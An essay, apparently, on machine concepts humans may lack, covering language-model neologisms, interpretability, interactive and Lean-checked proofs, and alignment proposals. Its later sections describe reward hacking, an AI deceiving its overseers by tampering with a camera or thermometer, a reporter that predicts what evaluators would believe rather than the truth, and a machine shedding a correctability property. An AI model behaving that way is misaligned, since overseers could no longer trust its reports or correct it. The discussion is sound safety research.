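Other problems have answers that a machine could find in principle, but a direct search would take far too long. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes to choose from, more than any computer could check. Most computer scientists believe that no method can find the shortest route quickly in every case, though nobody has proved it.

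Rees also suggests that brains and electronic machines may never know everything about themselves. One reason to think so is that a machine with 1,000 bits of memory needs all 1,000 just to record its own state, leaving none for anything else.

These limits don't settle the dispute over closure, because they apply to people and machines alike and the dispute is about whether one mind could understand something that another never could. Vlerick and Boudry exclude similar cases for the same reason. Humans can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could an alien in our position, so this isn't a defect of the human mind.

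The mathematical limits also leave room for better ideas. Mathematicians have found the shortest tour through tens of thousands of locations, and proved that it is the shortest, by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. No single method can solve the halting problem for every program, but people can still settle particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration finished determining which Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols eventually stop when they start on a blank tape. The one that runs longest before it stops takes 47,176,870 steps. To prove this, the collaborators had to show that various kinds of machine never stop, including some that behave in very complicated ways. A mind with better concepts might do the same for larger machines that no one has yet settled. The halting problem has no bearing on whether it could then teach those concepts to people.

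## Explaining and checking what humans did not discover

The researchers who taught AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters had no words for those ideas, so they used examples. One of those researchers, Been Kim, and two colleagues have since argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people should coin new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines handle badly. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept.

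### New words for machine concepts

A useful word has to be general enough to use again and specific enough to tell the listener something. Nobody needs a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table, and "thing" conveys almost nothing. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" can make sense of "houseboat" and "courthouse". Paragraph-long descriptions would be much harder to combine this way.

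A new label can also stop researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name, because whatever it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways researchers have yet to identify.

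Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any new concept, but they expect the description to be too long to use. If they are right, these concepts are "not yet conceived" rather than unlearnable, and a new word helps as a chunk does, by taking up less room in working memory. But naming something doesn't explain it. The citrus growers could have named whatever their stoves did to lemons and still not known that a gas was responsible.

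The three researchers also tried to capture a language model's own idea of a good answer. They had Gemma, a small Google model, score its own answers to various requests, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused when asked for one that was extremely not "good", saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma had scored lowest, so the word reflected something about its standards. The word had a modest effect on the scores, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of five.

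### The "lack" answer

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, October 2025) developed the method further. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added a new token to Gemma's vocabulary, gave it a copy of a neutral word's embedding and then adjusted only the new token's embedding. Gemma therefore behaved exactly as before whenever the new token was absent.

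For one word, each training example consisted of a question, the request "Give me a ... answer" with the new word in the gap, and a reply one sentence long. To measure success, they calculated

share of gap closed = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of this gap. Across seven such concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, the average share of the gap closed was 92 per cent.

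The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word. One suggestion was "lack". Although it looked like a mistake, asking an unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length to 15.8 sentences, closing 65 per cent of the gap. Gemma's tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to four.

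Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models much as the new word does although people see no connection. The concept itself is not machine-only, since people know what a short answer is and only its link to the word is unfamiliar. Even that link may be less strange than it looks, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that it should leave something out. Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so they may share the quirk because they share training data or methods.

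The example shows that a model's explanation can work for models and be useless to people. Longer explanations raise the same problem. The researchers asked Gemma a dozen open questions about each new word and had Gemini condense the replies into a description. Replacing the word with its description in a prompt closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 39 per cent for the best single synonyms. But this test measures how a description affects a model, and the researchers would have to test people, as the chess study did, to find out whether it taught them anything.

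Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were human ones. The closest to an exception was the concept of an answer to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. No simple human description picks out such answers. Gemma produced them 28 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67 per cent of the time when it contained a trained word. Gemma evidently learned to use some regularity reflected in Gemini's probabilities, but the experiment did not show what that regularity was.

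An unfamiliar word from a model is weak evidence of an unfamiliar idea. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B, using a new word for answers suited to schoolchildren. When asked about the word, the model occasionally produced words of its own, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and it defined "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word, which the model had never had to write in training.

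They also found that new words don't always combine as well as "house" and "boat" do. The schoolchild word closed 69 per cent of the gap by itself, but only 23 per cent when they added a second new word for short answers. Hewitt and colleagues got better results when they combined new words in Gemma.

### What a model can put into words

A model can describe a concept only if the concept can influence what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations with this influence in several of Anthropic's Claude models. They calculated how a small change in the numbers a given layer produces would alter the chance of each word appearing, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of any one text. The method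 can then be applied to a new text to give a ranked list of words that the model is in a position to use.

The list often includes words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list before the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers depended on the same pattern.

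Only a small part of each concept's representation has this role. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations into a part made from these word patterns and a remainder. The word part accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping only that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder.

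Models can also use information without having it ready to report. Claude could continue a Spanish passage, name its language or name an author who wrote in that language. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, Claude continued text that had a fixed line width and broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared on the list. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered correctly.

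Asking the model about line length was enough to bring the information into a form it could report. Asking may not always work. Cyclists keep their balance by steering slightly into a fall, but most can't explain this however often they are asked. A machine's account of its own methods could likewise be honest but leave out most of what it does.

At any layer, the word patterns explained less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. When the researchers examined features outside the word patterns, they found mostly grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking where a word falls in a sentence. These are hard to report for the same reason that a speaker's tongue movements are. This suggests that the other nine-tenths does not consist mainly of profound ideas that no language can express.

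The method isn't well suited to finding machine-only concepts, because it can name only concepts that have single-token names. Even "prompt injection", an ordinary term for hidden instructions that hijack a model, shows up as two separate words. A concept with no human name might appear as an odd mixture of words or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues found lists that made no sense to them, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without short names or content they failed to recognise.

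When the researchers suppressed the strongest word patterns in Claude, it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that needed several steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. This result is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to have new ideas explained, because it suggests that ideas a model reasons through in steps may be easier for it to explain than skills it has practised until they are automatic. That is an extrapolation from a few models and tasks, and it would offer little help with a program like AlphaZero, which has no words.

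### Two balls and a colour-blind person

When an explanation fails, people may still be able to check that a claim is true. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person can test this as follows:

1. Hold one ball in each hand and let the friend see them.
2. Put both hands behind your back and toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the balls.
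3. Show the balls again and ask whether you swapped them.
4. Repeat until you are satisfied.

A friend who sees a difference will be right every time. A friend who is bluffing can only guess, and has half a chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The colour-blind person ends up almost certain that the balls differ, but has no better idea of what red looks like and doesn't even know which ball is the red one.

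The test works only if the friend can't see the swap, for example in a mirror. Even then, passing shows only that the balls differ visibly, which is less than the friend claimed. If one ball had a tiny scratch, a friend who was also colour-blind could pass by looking for it. The person running the test has to take it on trust that the difference is one of colour.

### How far questioning can reach

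Computer scientists have studied tests of this kind since the 1980s under the name "interactive proofs". A prover, which may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a verifier, which has an ordinary computer, limited time and a supply of random numbers. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved a theorem, IP = PSPACE, that establishes exactly which claims the verifier can check. They are the claims that a computer could settle with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. ("Manageable" means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

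Asking questions seems to let a verifier check much more than reading a proof does, though nobody has proved this. One example is a game like chess, played on an enormous board with a limit on the number of moves. A written proof that White can force a win may have to cover every reply Black could make at every turn, which would make it too long for anyone to read. A verifier who asked the right questions could become practically certain of the result in a reasonable time.

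The main trick works even with small numbers. Suppose a machine claims that the four values of 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, add up to 12. The values are actually 0, 3, 2 and 6, which add up to 11. The verifier could add these four values directly, but a similar formula with 100 variables would have about 10³⁰ values.

Instead, the verifier asks the machine for a formula that gives the total over both values of *y* for any *x*. The correct formula is 5*x* + 3, which gives 3 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, for a total of 11. To support its false total, the machine has to send a different formula, such as 6*x* + 3, which gives 3 and 9, for a total of 12. The verifier then picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The machine's formula gives 63, but the original expression gives 20 for *y* = 0 and 33 for *y* = 1, a total of 53, so the verifier can tell that the formula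 is wrong.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier chooses *x* at random from a million numbers, at most one of those numbers will let the false formula pass. With 100 variables, the verifier asks for one formula per variable and works out the original expression only at the end. That takes about 100 rounds instead of 10³⁰ additions, and the chance of missing a lie is at most one in 10,000. Shamir's proof, which built on work by Carsten Lund and others, shows how to turn a much wider range of claims into sums that a verifier can check in a similar way.

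The theorem assumes that the claim is a complete mathematical statement. In the board game, the verifier has the whole position and all the rules, and nothing else can affect the answer. The verifier's random choices must also be unpredictable, since a machine able to predict that *x* would be 10 could send a formula that was correct only at 10.

The theorem also assumes that the machine can answer the verifier's questions, which concern strange intermediate totals rather than the claim itself. It places no limit on the prover's computing power. A real superintelligence would have limited computing power, so it might recognise a won position through some brilliant concept and still be unable to calculate those totals.

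### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have had to deal with proofs they can't fully follow since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. They showed that any map needing five must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer for more than a thousand hours to rule out every arrangement. Nobody could repeat that part by hand, and some mathematicians were reluctant to call the result a proof.

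In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four-color theorem that the proof assistant Coq could check in full. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Many mathematicians now use another proof assistant, Lean. The part of Lean that does the final check is small enough for experts to examine closely, and other programs can repeat its work. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a professor or a superintelligence.

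People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean's counting numbers don't include negative ones, so it treats 2 − 3 as 0. This means that subtracting a number and adding it back doesn't always return the original number, since 2 − 3 + 3 comes to 3. Lean will accept a proof that the rule fails, and someone who read the minus sign in the ordinary way might think the proof showed that ordinary arithmetic was wrong.

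A formal check can also improve understanding. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems because he wasn't certain the proof was right. A team led by Johan Commelin finished checking it in Lean in 2022. They had to work out exactly what each step needed, and Commelin found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's ingredients. Scholze said he had learned what made the proof work. But people did much of the translation into Lean themselves, and they might have learned far less if a machine had done it.

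### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to work out whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown is possible.

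Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proposed flow as a vortex that spirals in towards a point and stretches along its axis. The vortex gets faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations, including those for acceleration, pressure and viscosity, become enormous but cancel exactly.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of an AI agent worked on the problem. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, someone reading 16 hours a day would need about 950 years to read it all. Checking the proof doesn't require reading any of this, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found. Another AI model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

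Early reports disagreed about how much outsiders could check. OpenAI's announcement of its Navier-Stokes result links to both a written proof and a Lean version. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, published on the same date, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean proofs that two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had published for their own work. They had worked on a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and OpenAI recognises that they solved it first. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof had circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

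Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, though with some controversy. International Business Times, however, reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication before it can accept a proof. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

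Anyone with the Lean files can repeat the mechanical check, so the formal statement deserves the closest attention. The proof is meant to show that no smooth solution exists for a certain flow. The more conditions a definition places on a "solution", the easier it is to prove that none exists, so one careless condition could make the formal theorem true but uninteresting. The result is also narrower than the headlines suggest. According to Mint, OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the institute's official formulation. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so a proof of either could win the prize and still leave open whether a smooth flow can break down without such a force.

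The picture of a tightening vortex gives mathematicians a starting point for understanding the argument. They would also want to know why the cancellation works, whether it would survive a small disturbance and what it implies about other equations. No mathematician outside OpenAI who has followed the whole argument seems to have made a public statement yet.

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the institute's million-dollar problems. It also reports OpenAI's warning that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

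Those results need human referees in the usual way. If each manuscript took a week to check, one mathematician would need about 14 years to check all 722. The results with Lean proofs need less checking, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. It is far too early to know how many of the 722 are correct, let alone how many will teach mathematicians something.

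### Thurston on what proofs are for

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that they fail if they produce only correct theorems. He thought that people disputed the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which they couldn't learn from a list of cases that a computer had ruled out. In his view, the dispute had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

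Thurston found that correct proofs can harm a field. Early in his career he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject, partly because they expected him to solve everything in it. He concluded that his papers had given them theorems but too little of the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and the field grew.

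Releasing hundreds of machine proofs at once could drive people out of many fields for similar reasons. But the professional Go players who faced much stronger programs after 2016 kept looking for new moves, and their play improved. Mathematicians can also keep working on a correct proof by looking for a shorter version, finding out which of its assumptions are necessary, or asking a machine to explain it one step at a time.

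They may not always succeed. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues found a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, with 633 arrangements to rule out, but they still needed a computer. After half a century nobody has found a proof that a person can follow without one. There may be no short explanation, or finding one may require a concept that nobody has yet. A checked proof establishes that the theorem is true but doesn't show which of these is the case.

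### Claims that a proof cannot settle

People can check some claims easily even without a formal proof. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A machine's design for a lock or a bridge may also be hard to find but much easier to test. Proof assistants can check that a computer program meets a written specification, but not that the specification includes everything its users care about.

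Most claims about the world have premises that need evidence, so checking a proof isn't enough to establish them. Suppose a machine proves that lemons will turn yellow if a certain concentration of ethylene acts on certain genes. Lean can check the proof, but not whether there is any ethylene in the room. Shamir's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that the verifier already has every fact the answer depends on.

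A citrus grower could still test the claim without understanding it. The grower could heat one room with an electric heater, release a little ethylene into an unheated room and see which lemons changed colour. This would give good evidence within days, though it wouldn't prove that every variety of lemon responds the same way. Other claims are much harder to test. Forecasts of late complications from surgery, for example, can take years to confirm. If a machine predicted that a new tax would prevent a recession, nobody could observe the same country both with and without the tax.

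A good record of forecasts can partly substitute for an explanation. If a machine correctly answered 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions about the coming month, each with even odds, we would have reason to trust its next forecast of the same kind, because a guesser would get them all right only about once in a million attempts. We would have much less reason to trust its forecasts for the next century, since none of the questions tested those.

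Moral claims are even harder to check. Suppose a machine concludes that people are wrong to keep a certain kind of animal as pets. A checker could confirm that the conclusion follows from the machine's premises, but someone who finds the conclusion absurd can just as consistently reject one of those premises. Neither logic nor experiment would settle which of them is right. A survey would show what people believe, but that wouldn't help much if the machine claims they are all mistaken.

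People usually test a moral premise by considering cases and asking whether it seems right. If the premise depended on a concept they lacked, someone would have to teach them the concept first. Some philosophers believe that people can discover moral truths by reasoning alone, as they do in mathematics, though moral philosophers lack mathematicians' broad agreement on which axioms to start from.

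## What follows for aligning a mind with concepts we lack

If people couldn't check a superintelligence's moral conclusions, they would have a strong reason to make sure beforehand that it wanted what they want, which AI researchers call alignment. In most versions, people tell the machine in some form what matters to them, and they can only do that with concepts they already have. A machine with more concepts would also have more options, and human instructions might not apply well to those options.

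Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, because any option a person can describe is one that a person has thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer works around this with an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans. In each, he assumes that the alignment worked technically and asks whether the ants got what they needed. The humans have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and nobody may upgrade the ants' brains.

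### Seven ways to serve ants

In the first memoir, the humans care only about tasks that ants understand, so they build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. This is alignment as obedience in specific jobs. The humans never develop a science of disease, and when ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans carry on with their work.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and spear them. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. People could have foreseen the researchers' usual examples, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants had no way to predict the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

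In the next case, humans may study the world in their spare time but still treat the ants exactly as before. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it. Conitzer thinks this could result from training a system to copy demonstrations, or from forbidding it to act on theories that its masters can't understand.

The fourth group is allowed only to give information. This resembles "Scientist AI", a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that answers questions but does not act. The humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though an ant that knows about a predator can't always escape it. They can't explain infectious disease to the ants.

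In the fifth memoir, the humans may use any theory they like, but may take only actions the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug because it is too far from anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

The sixth approach makes a few things sacred and leaves the rest to the humans. They may not move or alter an anthill, but they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to ant safety and plan to move the Earth as the sun changes. The ants survive without knowing what a planet is. Conitzer grants that some people would accept this outcome, but the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even if their hills had to be slightly different.

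Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council corresponds to an AI designed to be uncertain about human preferences and to infer them from behaviour. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would be very different creatures. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

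The fungus stories depend on ants being unable to learn what a fungus is, however well someone teaches them. If people could learn a machine's concepts but haven't thought of them yet, a machine that could only talk would be far more useful to them. It could teach doctors the missing concept, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, and the doctors could make the drug themselves. The anteater farms are more worrying because they would harm the ants whether or not the ants could have learned about farming. A machine's plan could likewise harm people who were able to understand it but didn't think of it in time.

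### Weaker machines and unsolved philosophy

Conitzer asks why talented researchers work on methods that would fail the ants. He suspects that many of them have a more modest machine in mind, and lists several possibilities:

- AI may surpass people without getting very far ahead. If a gifted person could nearly match it on one subject after a lifetime of study, people could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer finds this hard to believe. He notes that physicists have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics in a century.
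- AI may be vastly better at some things and worse at others. It might be able to engineer a deadly organism and yet be unable to keep itself running for more than a year. Conitzer considers this more realistic, and it fits the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.
- AI may imitate people extremely well with little understanding, and be dangerous through speed and scale or through gradual damage to society.
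- AI may fall short of superintelligence but be able to build one. People would then want to prevent it from doing so, or get its help in doing so responsibly, although it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence.
- AI may be intellectually superior but have no access to what it is like to be a person. In that case people would have something to teach it.

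He adds that researchers may choose these methods because they are concrete enough to test, and that some of the outcomes in the memoirs may be good enough to settle for.

Conitzer suggests that aligning a machine that is to people as people are to ants may be "philosophy-complete". Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would solve every other problem in the class. By analogy, anyone who aligned a superintelligence really well would have had to resolve all the sensible problems of philosophy.

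His main example is moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If it is true, people might be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, which would be better than they are at finding those facts. If it is false, the machine can't use such facts to correct its instructions, so mistakes in the instructions matter more. Even if moral realism is true, the right thing to do might be to let humanity die out slowly and fill the universe with a society of lizards, and people might refuse.

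Conitzer connects alignment with only a few philosophical problems, so calling it "complete" is an exaggeration or at least a conjecture. It is hard to see, for example, how aligning a machine would settle whether numbers exist. Computer scientists often find good but imperfect solutions to complete problems, and Conitzer hopes for the same here, perhaps with help from weaker AI or after a long period of reflection.

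### Translating the machine's model of a vault

A more limited aim is to get honest answers from a machine about things people already care about. To explain why this is difficult, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond. Its predictor takes images from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video they rate highest.

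The owner can't follow the more complicated plans. One plan might stop a thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Both would produce the same reassuring video. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

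The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator finds out what the predictor's model implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people.

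Suppose training includes 1,000 questions. If people label all of them correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If people mislabel five, the simulator can reproduce those mistakes and still score 1,000, while the honest translator scores 995.

Translation is fairly easy if the two models divide the world in compatible ways. The owner might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The reporter can search the points until it finds the diamond, then choose the owner's description that fits that location.

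Translation is much harder if the predictor groups objects differently from the owner. Suppose the predictor sorts objects by how they will affect later images. It might put a diamond and a good glass copy in one category and a diamond under a failing lamp in another, so that neither category means "diamond". If nobody used a good copy during training, a reporter could translate the first category as "diamond" and make no mistakes until a thief swapped the diamond for a copy. The predictor might still contain the information that would expose the theft, but spread over many variables that nobody knew how to combine.

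Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for finding the right correspondence between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC, the research organisation that published their report, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty. A machine might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict politics from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where people wouldn't recognise the machine's categories as abstractions.

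One proposed way to make training favour the translator is to penalise complexity, because the simulator needs a whole model of human thought while the translator needs only rules that link two sets of concepts. But if the predictor's model is built on physical fields, those rules have to lead from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to diamonds. With enough layers, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.

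Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the finished video, which the simulator needs and the translator doesn't. A careful robber defeats this as well. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, a reporter can already predict that people will think the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point finishes sooner than an honest one.

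These counterexamples show that the methods are not guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, but they do not rule out that simple methods might work on the networks people actually build.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that part of the problem would remain even if people and machines had the same concepts. They consider training that rewards answers according to an evaluator's best judgment and has no other way to choose among equally capable systems. If the evaluator judges correctly throughout training but would make mistakes in some other situation, this training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator's judgments. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the judgments, because that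 earns the most reward.

The theorem doesn't establish how often honest systems would emerge or cover methods that inspect a network's internal workings. It also assumes that the machine and its developers use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the machine's model.

Christiano and colleagues avoid part of that difficulty by requiring the machine only to answer questions that people already understand, not to explain new concepts. Suppose people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, ask a machine whose model of disease includes viruses whether miasma made ten party guests ill. If the guests had flu, Christiano and colleagues think the answer should roughly be yes, since something real causes the pattern that these people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. Such answers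 could warn people about a poisoner and still leave them with a false theory of disease.

### When a goal refers to things that aren't there

A machine's goal can also become undefined when its model of what exists changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in the world as the agent understands it.

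One way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which don't change when its theory does. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the room, not the thermometer reading. An agent that cared only about the reading could tamper with the thermometer, just as the vault's AI could tamper with the camera.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. For each state *s* in the new model, the agent works out how far it counts as each state *r* in the old one, then calculates

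new value of *s* = sum over all *r* of *φ*(*r*|*s*) × (old value of *r*)

where *φ*(*r*|*s*) is the probability that *s* corresponds to *r*. To find good values for *φ*, he also uses a second map that leads from the old model back to the new one. The agent translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back. It compares this with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the two models predict it will see. The best pair of maps is the one that makes the total disagreement smallest.

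De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows how the best maps from ten searches matched the squares. The last column adds a different goal to show what the same map would do with it.

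| Square in the new model | Counts as, in the old model | Value if the goal was old square 4 (the right end) | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to square 4. That is correct if its owner wanted it next to the end, but wrong if the owner wanted it three squares from the left. The owner's instruction fitted both descriptions when the corridor seemed to have four squares. We can't tell which description the owner had in mind by comparing the two models' predictions.

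De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large models. Christiano and colleagues think it would fail in the worst case, for reasons similar to those that make their own proposals fail.

The problem is harder when nothing in the new model corresponds to what people cared about. Conitzer mentions people who care what happens to ghosts, and a machine that realises there are none. De Blanc's formula would still give every state a value, because the probabilities for each state have to add up to 1, but the values might be meaningless.

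A change in a machine's concepts could undo a safety rule. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical machine that has a useful safety property, such as letting people correct it, but later stops believing that human beings are a real category. It is unclear what the machine would then do. Developers could try to keep its concepts fixed, but a machine that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn much.

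### What people would want if they understood more

One reply is to base the machine's goal on what people would want if they knew better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes this as the aim for a friendly AI. The LessWrong Wiki's article of the same name illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would go against his decision but give him what he wanted.

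Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets out the full version, in which a superintelligence would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, had considered all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act on those wishes only to the extent that most people would then share them.

This reply has a serious drawback, because the machine has to get a very complicated prediction right before anyone can check it. Arbital recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a machine with complicated targets. Even a correct prediction might give little guidance if better-informed people would still disagree with one another.

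Fred is also an unusually easy case because he already knows what a diamond is and lacks only one fact. If people lack a concept, the machine has to decide how they would have learned it. LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* includes the condition that people "had grown up farther together", but they could have done so in many ways, and might have ended up with different values. If they could never learn the concept, the machine has to model a different sort of mind and predict what that mind would want, which is the step where Conitzer's Council got stuck.

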